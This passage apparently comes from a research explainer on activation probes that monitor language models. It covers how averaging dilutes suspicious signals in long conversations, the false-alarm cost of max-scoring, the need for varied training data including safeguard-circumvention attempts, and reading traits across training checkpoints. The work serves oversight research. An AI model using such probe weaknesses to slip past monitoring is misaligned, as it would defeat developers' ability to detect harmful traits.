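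Existing probes failed when the inputs changed. Those that worked on short inputs often did badly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages activations across all tokens, because 100 suspicious tokens make up half of the average in a 200-token prompt but only 0.1% in a 100,000-token conversation. A probe that uses the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but each extra harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that handled long inputs better, but found that the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

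As a model learns to work on longer tasks during a training run, its transcripts grow, and a readout based on each transcript's highest activation could rise even if the model's traits stay the same. Comparing transcripts of similar length would reduce this problem. Running a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint avoids it, but those prompts won't cover the new situations in which a trait may first appear. A developer therefore needs readings from both the training transcripts and the fixed prompts, with a separate threshold for each.
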